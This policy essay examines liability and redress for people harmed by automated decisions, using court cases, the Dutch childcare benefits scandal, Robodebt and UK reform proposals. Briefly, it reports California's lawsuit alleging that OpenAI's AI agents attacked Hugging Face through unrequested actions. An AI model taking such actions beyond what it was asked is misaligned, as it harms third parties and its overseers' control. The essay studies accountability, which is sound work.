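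Security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents like human agents, making whoever deploys one responsible for what it does. Otherwise, he warns, a company could escape liability by replacing its employees with software. Under this rule, the mortgage applicant would sue the bank. The rule would not settle whether the bank owed her a duty or whether she could recover a financial loss.

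The developer may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported his claim that no person had considered his application.

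Workday argued that the employers, not their software supplier, made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action by applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

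The agency theory could help other claimants because it lets one person sue the company whose software many employers share. However, it depends on American anti-discrimination law and does not make a supplier liable for every bad recommendation. A supplier could also argue that the employers kept the decision for themselves, citing as evidence employees who actually review each application.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test whether a company is liable for actions by its AI agents that nobody requested. The state sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Foreseeability is central to negligence and bears on the responsibility gap that Matthias described. If a court agrees with California,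 OpenAI could be responsible for a kind of behaviour it should have expected, even if nobody could have predicted the agents' exact steps.

The claimant is a state, so a victory would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face or its users. They might still have to bring their own claims and prove their own losses.

### Fault or strict liability

Strict liability would avoid the difficulty of proving a breach, because the defendant pays for certain harms however careful it was. Product liability is a partial version, since the claimant must still prove a defect.

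Bertolini recommends full strict liability for high-risk AI. Victims would claim against a single operator, meaning whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, or against the provider and deployer as defined in the AI Act. Whoever paid the victim could then recover money from others in the supply chain. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by lawyers at Covington, explains that a company could not escape liability by showing that it had acted diligently. The main exceptions would be events beyond anyone's control and, possibly, reckless behaviour by the claimant. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposed rule would not restrict compensation to listed types of damage.

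The mortgage applicant would then not have to show how many files the employee had or whether a better reviewer would have caught the mistake.

Bertolini considered four options for the EU. He ranked a strict liability rule first and a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems second. He thought simply withdrawing the Commission's directive would lead to different rules in each country. Adopting it unchanged would be even worse, in his view, because it would cause much the same confusion and obstruct a better law later. He expected courts to turn to more familiar national rules because claimants would have to prove so much to benefit from the directive's presumptions. The study is his own work and does not represent the Parliament's position.

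The two kinds of liability also give a bank different reasons to invest in oversight. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 60 people a year, each of whom loses €10,000. Proper human review would cost €200,000 a year and prevent half of these refusals.

| Rule | Bank's yearly cost without proper review | Bank's yearly cost with proper review | Compensation for the 30 people whom review misses |
|---|---|---|---|
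| Strict liability, everyone claims | €600,000 | €500,000 | Yes |
| Fault, everyone affected can prove it | €300,000 | €200,000 | No |
| Fault, two people can prove it | €20,000 | €200,000 | No |

If claimants could easily prove fault, the bank would save €100,000 a year under either rule by doing proper review. When hardly anyone can prove a breach, a fault-based rule fails as an incentive. Even when it works, 30 people get no compensation because the bank was careful and made an honest mistake.

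Under strict liability, the bank saves money by introducing proper review only if more than two-thirds of the people it wrongly refuses make a claim. People who never learn that software scored them will not claim under any liability rule.

There is little evidence that liability encourages companies to prevent harm. The Commission expected that it would, and Frattone similarly thinks it would encourage compliance with the AI Act. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, and gives more weight to safety regulation and reputation. He therefore defends strict liability mainly as a way to compensate people.

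The Commission postponed a decision on strict liability in 2022 because national legal traditions differed and because it thought the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available. The second reason is weaker now. Before Bertolini's study appeared, Frattone warned that strict liability for everyone who uses a high-risk system could be disproportionate for those without technical expertise. A small employer that buys a hiring tool, for example, may be unable to inspect it, though it could recover some of the cost from the provider if the provider is still in business.

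Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, argues for keeping fault-based liability and letting national courts adapt it. Duffourc criticises the withdrawn proposal for not addressing who is at fault when an opaque system causes harm. But she thinks rules that develop from national practice may work better than rules imposed by the EU, since negligence depends heavily on context and local legal traditions. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for the first cases, and a person who has just lost a house probably can't afford to.

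Strict liability is also harder to apply to lending than to a car crash, because a broken leg is clearly a harm, while a refused loan may be a correct decision. If the bank had to compensate everyone its system refused, it would pay people who could never have afforded the mortgage. A workable rule would need to define a wrong refusal, for example as one based on inaccurate data, unlawful discrimination or a departure from the bank's own lending criteria. The applicant would have to prove that the refusal met that definition, so some of the dispute over proof would remain.

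I think strict liability for defined errors would suit decisions about people better than strict liability for every adverse result. A bank that refused an applicant because it counted another person's debts as the applicant's would owe compensation, whether or not its oversight was adequate. If the complaint is that the system weighed correct information badly, a fault-based claim with strong disclosure rules seems fairer.

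### When the defendant cannot pay

Winning a case does not guarantee payment. Character.AI, an AI companion service once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

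Lenders whose loans are secured on a bankrupt company's assets usually get paid first. People with claims for damages generally share what remains with the other creditors. If the company owed this second group $320 million in total and had $32 million left, someone with a $1 million judgment would receive $100,000.

The choice of defendant therefore matters as much as the legal argument. The mortgage applicant would probably rather sue a large bank than a small software company, even if the software company made the worse mistake. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage under the Product Liability Directive, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, which must then pursue the others for their shares. If none can pay, the directive allows, but does not require, Member States to compensate victims through special schemes.

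## What people harmed by automated decisions go through

Someone harmed by an automated decision has to discover the harm, find a body that will hear the complaint, gather evidence, and then deal with that body's decision. These stages can overlap, because new evidence sometimes points to a different defendant or regulator. Many claims end long before a judgment, and a defendant's bankruptcy matters only to people who get that far.

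### Discovering the harm

In February 2017, Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to guide its policing. The public learned about it in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a paper that mentioned it. During those 20 months, a resident could have complained about how an officer behaved, but had no reason to ask whether software had sent the officer to the area.

A harm can also go unnoticed because each decision looks ordinary. iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online, used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant found out when she sent an otherwise identical application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to the more than 200 applicants it had rejected. The mortgage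 applicant could not safely try the same test, because lying on a loan application is usually a crime.

### Finding the right body

In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He wrote that no appeal had worked. Apple's name was on the card, but the bank Goldman Sachs decided the limits, so customers naturally contacted a company that had not made the decision.

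His posts spread widely, his wife's limit went up, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. In March 2021 the regulator reported that it had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The couple may have been wrong about the cause, but they still needed someone to explain the real one. A customer without a large online following would have had to find the regulator on their own.

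### Gathering evidence

The Houston teachers who sued over their algorithmic performance scores knew about the system and knew whom to sue, but could not check the scores. SAS Institute, which made the software, treated its calculations as a trade secret. The school district also would not correct mistakes promptly, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

The teachers did not have to prove that any score was wrong, because they argued that being unable to check the scores was itself unfair. The argument worked because the US Constitution requires public employers to follow a fair procedure. A private bank has no such constitutional duty, so a rejected borrower would normally have to rely on other laws to get the evidence.

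### Receiving and answering a decision

Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula the state used to set their care budgets. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces the case over 14 years. Idaho claimed the formula was a trade secret, so the claimants, like the Houston teachers, argued that they had no meaningful way to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the system, but it had not fully done so by 2026.

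A claimant who loses has to decide whether to appeal or try another body. A claimant who wins may still have years of work left, as the Idaho case shows, and Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to plan for enforcement as a separate stage.

### How many people get through

An illustrative calculation, with invented rates, shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions with a system that gets 4% of them wrong:

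- The system makes 4,000 errors.
- Human reviewers catch 30% of these, leaving 2,800.
- Half of the people affected learn that a system was used, which is 1,400.
- A tenth of those complain, which is 140.
- Half of the complaints succeed, so 70 people get a correction.

Those 70 are 2.5% of the 2,800 people affected by errors the reviewers missed. The organisation might see only 140 complaints in 100,000 decisions and conclude that its system is working well.

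| Change | Errors left after review | Corrected after a complaint | People left with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 70 | 2,730 |
| Everyone learns about the system | 2,800 | 140 | 2,660 |
| Every complaint succeeds | 2,800 | 140 | 2,660 |
| Half of those who know complain | 2,800 | 350 | 2,450 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 1,600 | 40 | 1,560 |

Better review helps most overall because it spares 1,200 more people the need to complain. But when reviewers still miss an error, the person affected has the same 2.5% chance of getting it corrected. The mammography experiments also suggest that doubling the reviewers' success rate would be difficult.

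For people whom review has already failed, the share who complain matters most. Doubling any of the last three rates doubles the number of corrections, but two of them start at 50% and can at most double, while the complaint rate starts at 10% and could rise tenfold. A complaint rate this low is realistic. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed against fewer than 12% of refusals.

The rates would probably not stay independent in practice. If complaining became easier, more people with weak cases would complain, and the success rate might fall. An organisation could also use one successful complaint to look for everyone with the same error, who then would not have to complain.

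### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two governments have had to correct wrong decisions on a very large scale, and neither had used advanced AI. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates, and checked the details later. From 2013, a risk model helped choose which applications an official should examine. Pi and colleagues note that the model treated foreign and dual nationality as risk factors.

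Officials checked the files the model picked, but they were not told why it had picked them. They also interpreted the law very strictly. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or could not prove the payment, might have to return the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In other cases, fraud investigators who suspected a childcare agency stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it. These parents would have faced problems even if the authority had not had a risk model.

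Parents who objected often waited a long time and received incomplete files. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on it. In August 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group. The courts were little help, because the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

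A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In December 2021 the data protection authority, also a state body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

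### What Dutch redress has cost

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 just before it resigned. According to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025, and the ministry's redress agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The average award was €40,418. Each recognised parent has a personal case handler, who explains what went wrong and apologises on behalf of the government.

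The agency assessed most applicants twice. About 14,740 parents, a third of all those it recognised, failed a quick first check and succeeded only at a fuller assessment. The second assessors had more time and information, and parents had more chance to tell their story. This seems to be good evidence for appeals in which affected people can give their own account.

But NL Times reports in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) that the newspaper NRC found at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not really victims. NRC based this on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, nearly half of the awards went to the wrong people, and the first check may have been correct about some of the 14,740.

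Parents had filed 19,903 objections to the redress agency's decisions by the end of 2025, and the agency had closed 11,200 of them. Nearly half of the closed objections ended without a formal ruling, often because the agency and the parent settled. The agency fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections it ruled on. The Ministerie van Financiën also reports that most payments after the fuller assessment came so late that the state owed interest on them.

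The total budget for 2020 to 2028 was €11.3 billion, including about €7 billion for the years up to 2025. The awards come to a little under €1.8 billion, about a sixth of the total. The rest includes cancelled debts, further damages, help from local councils, separate schemes for children and former partners, and a redress agency with nearly 1,900 full-time posts. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget closer to €12 billion. Sandra Palmen, the minister interviewed, wrote the 2017 memo and is now in charge of redress.

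Parents whose losses exceed the standard award can claim more in either of two ways. An online government service can make an offer after about a month. A foundation set up by Princess Laurentien listens to each parent's account and then works out a sum. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation takes about three times as long, yet four out of five parents choose it. They may want someone to hear what happened to them as well as pay them.

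In September 2026 the foundation was closing about 300 claims a month, but it needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, the member of parliament Moinat (2026) cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before the foundation took up their claims. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October the government was expected to miss the target, and that Palmen said a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

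The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The children had sued in their own right. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, asked Palmen parliamentary questions about the ruling. If the ruling applies to other families, the cost of compensation could rise again.

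### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records to find those who had been overpaid. It did not need a risk model to do this. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

In an illustrative case, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. The scheme averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. It therefore treats her as having hidden A$13,000 of income, and bills her for benefits she was entitled to.

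Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches like this and could ask employers for payslips before claiming a debt. The government removed most of that work. The system sent letters automatically, and recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the system kept the averaged income figure.

The scheme continued for years despite complaints. The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended improvements in 2017 but did not establish whether averaging was legal. From that year, members of a review tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averages. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so people who won no longer owed the debt, but others continued to receive bills. In November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna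 Amato, sued, the government accepted in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid.

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It criticised officials for giving "little thought" to the effect on recipients, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

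### What Australian redress has cost

The Daily Aus values an earlier package, from 2020 to 2022, at A$1.8 billion. Most of that was money the government should never have demanded. The Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Refunds and cancelled debts are restitution and do not compensate anyone for years of worry or for dealing with debt collectors. A class action settled in 2021 added A$112 million.

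The victims' lawyers appealed against that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on June 23, 2026. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* adds that the government set aside up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland, whose party was in opposition when the scheme began, called it "illegal and immoral".

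Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share the A$475 million Robodebt settlement. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had been pursued twice for a debt of more than A$14,000. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the lawyers administering the settlement expect to begin payments before the end of 2026. That is more than ten years after the Robodebt pilot.

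The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by March 6, 2026 to receive anything, and those who missed the deadline lost their claim. The number who registered was less than a third of the number the court had found to be wrongly billed, though some of those who didn't register may not have been eligible. The Dutch redress agency avoided this problem in a smaller scheme for people the tax authority had wronged over other benefits, such as help with rent. It already knew who they were and contacted them itself, and about 4,800 had received payments by the end of 2025.

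The two countries made different mistakes in providing redress. The Dutch government promised a large minimum sum before it knew how many people qualified, then had to examine almost 70,000 files. Australia quickly returned most of the money it had taken, but paid little for the harm until victims had fought two rounds of a class action. Both governments would have saved a great deal if they had followed their own lawyers' advice.

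### How organisations respond to AI harms

Private companies and public agencies often resist complaints in similar ways. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of whoever built, used or governed an AI system. Using news reports, official statements and court documents, they identified six kinds of response.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday said that employers, not its software, made the hiring decisions |
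| Deny or play down the harm | An eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot |
| Restrict the challenge | Arkansas argued that people whose care it had cut could not sue until they had exhausted its own appeals |
| Defend the algorithm | Arkansas called its system "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its care formula was a trade secret |
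| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the practice in the meantime |

Several of these responses eventually failed. The charity withdrew its accusation, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the state's argument. But the people complaining had to spend time and money dealing with each one, and a large organisation can usually spare both more easily than they can.

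Some disputes ended quickly. In December 2020 Stanford University used an algorithm to allocate its first 5,000 doses of Covid vaccine, and only seven went to residents (junior doctors). The university changed its plan within days of their protests. Pi and colleagues found three other cases that ended within a year, including the British exam grades. In all four, the harm was obvious, people could see who had caused it, and the organisation could easily switch to an alternative. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage may have none of these advantages.

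An organisation can also help individuals without fixing its system, or the reverse. Arkansas restored lost benefits to the people who sued but resisted an audit of its algorithm. Character.AI restricted children's use of its chatbots before any of the families suing it had obtained a remedy.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI and held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that record a response from the developer or deployer, and 48 incidents had at least one such report. The researchers read those reports and found that only five were official statements the organisation had volunteered. Most of the rest were comments given to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders.

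In the five official statements, the organisations promised to learn from what had happened but did not explain what they had learned or what they would change. These findings do not cover compensation, which a company may pay privately, and a missing statement may only mean that nobody added it to the database.

Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew a response less often when everyone knew who was responsible. The same organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible, mostly involving deepfakes, drew a disproportionate share of responses because outsiders such as parents and legislators reacted instead.

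A company's response may also depend on the victim's status. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because it rests on very few cases.

Neither study can show how common any response is. Both depend heavily on English-language news, which favours surprising and controversial cases. They are also not independent, because Pi and colleagues drew some of their candidate cases from the 48 incidents in the earlier study. Both studies would probably omit cases where a bank quietly corrects a rating and compensates the applicant, or where an applicant never learns that software rated her.

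## Proposals for linking oversight to remedies outside the courts

Organisations sometimes find their own errors before anyone complains. Suppose the mortgage applicant's bank checks a sample of its refusals and discovers that the scoring system has been counting previous tenants' missed payments against the people who now live at their addresses. The error has affected 400 refused applicants in two years, and 150 of them would otherwise have got a loan. The AI Act does not oblige the bank to tell them. If they had to find out and complain, about four of the 150 would get a correction at the 2.5% success rate in the earlier illustration.

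Seven proposals would change what happens after the bank finds the error. Some would make the bank act without being asked, and others would let the applicants seek a remedy outside the courts.

### The Joint Committee's findings

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is the latest official case for change in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published it on September 14 after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions.

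It found that gaps between regulators leave people harmed by AI unable to get redress. It also found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and money and are less able to spot risks. That criticism is convincing when the fault lies in the model. It fits the mortgage case less well, because the bank, not the software company, gave its employee 60 files a day and no authority to reject a score.

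The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached much the same view of oversight as Green. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of the report, states that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not sufficient" to make human involvement meaningful. The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR.

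Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 numbered findings. The main one is a dedicated AI bill, which would set stricter duties for riskier systems, ban some uses and require prior approval for others. Every company in the supply chain would have to take steps appropriate to its role to prevent harm. Organisations would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

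The committee also wants a single independent regulator that people could go to with concerns about AI. The powers listed in the committee's summary include setting codes of practice and transparency requirements and punishing wrongdoing, but not ordering a company to compensate anyone. With only those powers, the regulator could fine the bank, but the 150 applicants could still be left without a loan or compensation.

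### The government's position

The government had two months to respond, until November 14. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on December 1, ten campaigners and experts told the Prime Minister that the deadline had passed without a reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

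Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Two days after the committee's report, a government spokesperson said that the existing framework may not always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan (2026), the Minister for AI, told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems.

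On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public confidence that AI is a force for good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). None of them covers redress for individuals. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can oversee them.

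Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds defended this approach on December 6, saying that making the risks go away is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He was talking about the most advanced models, and foreign companies build many of them. His argument is much weaker for a British bank's treatment of British applicants, which Parliament can regulate without international agreement.

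### Records that claimants can see

A rule could entitle affected people to a record of the oversight on request, which would be simpler than the disclosure orders in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The record would include what the overseer's screen displayed, when they opened and closed the file, and whether they changed the result and why. An applicant could then see, for example, that the missed payments that were counted against her were from before she moved in.

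European law already partly provides for this. In June 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a customer of a Finnish bank could find out when and why its staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees had done so.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much such records can matter. Because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing from local branches, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran them. When 555 claimants sued, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing a log in which the software's supplier, Fujitsu, had recorded known errors. The log helped persuade the High Court in 2019 that faults in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them with about £12 million.

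Storage would be cheap, since 100,000 decisions at 50 kilobytes each would fill only five gigabytes. Answering requests would cost more because someone has to remove other people's data and genuine trade secrets.

The main objection is that detailed records put employees under surveillance and could encourage them to keep files open longer to look thorough. Withholding names, as the Finnish ruling allows, would partly address this, as would a ban on using the records to set individual targets. Claimants who found a problem in the records would still need someone to correct it.

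### Telling people about errors

The Joint Committee wants organisations to disclose that they use AI. A duty to disclose errors would go further. English health care has had such a duty since 2014, after a public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital recommended it. When an incident causes significant harm, the hospital must tell the patient, explain what it knows and apologise.

Under a similar rule, the bank would write to everyone the address error had affected. The letter would explain whether the error changed the result and how to get a new decision. Most of the cost would come from identifying who should receive it.

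The main difficulty with this proposal is that a bank required to disclose its errors has a reason not to look for them. The duty to disclose would therefore need to come with compulsory checks, such as the monitoring Gaube and colleagues recommend or a yearly review of a random sample of refusals. The penalty for not checking would have to be higher than the likely cost to the bank of any errors the checks might find.

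Companies also fear that letters admitting errors would invite lawsuits, but experience in medicine suggests otherwise. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors and offer compensation where care had been unreasonable. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims may have been falling across the state anyway, and the hospitals also offered compensation, so a bank that only apologised might not see the same result. Under a 2006 law in England and Wales, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

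### Correcting every similar case

Applicants who receive a letter still have to act on it. When complaints reveal a recurring problem, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already expects firms to consider whether customers who have not complained may have suffered from it too. A duty to correct similar cases would require organisations to fix the problem for those people as well, and it would apply beyond finance.

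The bank would search its logs for refusals that relied on the faulty address data, remove that data and score the applications again. It would then offer a new decision to the 150 people who should have been approved. Rechecking all 400 files would cost £8,000 if each took half an hour and cost £20.

Michigan's unemployment agency carried out a search like this after a lawsuit. From 2013 to 2015, it had used software to accuse people of benefit fraud. The agency reviewed 62,784 of these findings and reversed about 70% of them. Of the findings made by software alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of those that involved a person. Human involvement may have nearly halved the error rate, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even with human involvement, nearly 10,000 people were wrongly accused and needed the later search. The agency refunded about $21 million.

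Searches for affected people cost least when an organisation already holds the data. In 2021 the British government estimated that it had underpaid about 134,000 pensioners by a total of more than £1 billion. It expected to spend about £24 million on staff to find and correct the cases, or less than 3p for every pound it owed.

Product recalls are a less efficient precedent. American carmakers must report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days, normally write to owners within 60 days after that, and fix the car free of charge, but owners have historically brought in only about two-thirds of recalled cars. A bank has an advantage because it can rescore an application without the customer coming in.

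Companies would probably object that they cannot tell which cases are "similar", particularly when a model uses hundreds of factors. A duty limited to identified errors, such as data about the wrong person, would be workable, but it would not cover a system that predicts badly. Finding similar cases also depends on old records, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short to find most of the applicants the bank refused over two years.

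### An AI ombudsman

Some errors will come to light only because a customer complains, and some customers will dispute the bank's correction. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 report *Regulating AI in the UK* suggested that the government explore an AI ombudsman to help people affected by AI resolve disputes.

The Financial Ombudsman Service is the obvious model. A customer complains to the bank, which generally has eight weeks to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory or late, the customer can go to the ombudsman free of charge, normally within six months of the bank's final response. The ombudsman gathers evidence from both sides and decides what is fair and reasonable. The decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. In the year to March 2026, the ombudsman could award up to £445,000 for recent cases.

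The service received more than 300,000 new complaints in 2024–25 and upheld about a third of those it decided. Financial firms fund it through a levy and case fees. The standard case fee in 2025–26 was £650, whether or not the firm won. An AI ombudsman with 20,000 cases a year would raise £13 million by charging the same fee, though it would probably need more at first to hire technical experts.

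For the mortgage applicant, a new AI ombudsman would mostly duplicate the ombudsman she can already use, and might delay her complaint while the two bodies decided whether it was about AI. The case for an AI ombudsman is stronger in hiring, where Britain has no such service. The new body could accept only complaints that no existing ombudsman covers, refer the rest to the ombudsmen that do cover them, and share its technical experts with those ombudsmen.

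An AI ombudsman could check whether an employer applied its hiring criteria fairly, even if, as employers might argue, it cannot decide who deserved a job. The financial ombudsman does much the same with loans, generally leaving lending criteria to the lender and checking whether the lender applied them fairly. An AI ombudsman could order an employer to reconsider an application that software had misread, without ordering it to hire anyone.

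### Repayment orders by regulators

An ombudsman usually decides one complaint at a time, but a regulator with the power to order repayment can deal with all 400 refused applicants at once. The FCA can already require firms to set up redress schemes when many customers have lost money through a breach of its rules. The UK's data protection regulator can order an organisation to correct data and can fine it, but cannot award compensation. If Parliament creates the regulator the Joint Committee wants, it could also give that regulator the FCA's power to require redress schemes.

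In December 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank Wells Fargo to pay customers more than $2 billion, on top of a $1.7 billion penalty. The bank's failures had affected over 16 million accounts and included wrongly denying changes to mortgage terms. Wells Fargo had disclosed in 2018 that a software error had led it to wrongly deny such changes to about 870 struggling borrowers, 545 of whom had lost their homes. For those who lost their homes, as for the mortgage applicant, money could be only a partial remedy.

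Under such a power, the regulator would confirm the address error, decide who was eligible, and set a formula and deadline for payment by the bank, which would fund the scheme. The regulator would need investigators who understand scoring systems. Companies can fairly object that one mistaken order could cost them millions, so they would need a right to appeal to a tribunal. The regulator could still order them to correct the data during the appeal.

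### Complaints by representative bodies

Regulators also have to learn about a problem before they can order a remedy. British consumer law has a procedure for the kind of group complaint that Chatham House recommends. Since 2003, bodies such as Citizens Advice and Which? have been able to make a "super-complaint" about a market that seems to harm consumers. The regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

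Citizens Advice made a super-complaint in 2005 about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many borrowers who did not need it or could not claim on it. Firms eventually paid customers £38.3 billion, most of it after the banks lost a court challenge in 2011. The complaint was one of several causes of these payments. The regulator had to respond to it within 90 days, but that deadline did not apply to the remedy.

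An organisation that advises rejected borrowers might notice that many of them had recently moved house, and complain about the pattern without proving what happened in any individual case. The regulator would then investigate and, if it had the power, order a search and repayment. The main costs would fall on the regulator and on charities, which need money and data to spot such patterns.

Super-complaints about markets do not cover job candidates or benefits claimants, but Parliament could extend them, as it did for policing. It could also let non-profit bodies complain about misuse of data without a mandate from the people affected, an option in the GDPR that the UK government decided against in 2021.

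Critics worry that campaigners would choose cases for publicity and speak for people who had not asked them to. Allowing only approved bodies to bring super-complaints reduces the first risk. The second matters less than in a class action, because a super-complaint does not settle anyone's claim, so the applicant could still bring her own.

### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

None of these measures guarantees that there will be money to compensate victims. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, together with the strict liability that Bertolini later recommended. Victims could have received up to €2 million for death or injury, and up to €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. A lost house purchase might have qualified. The European Commission did not include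 compulsory insurance in its 2022 proposal.

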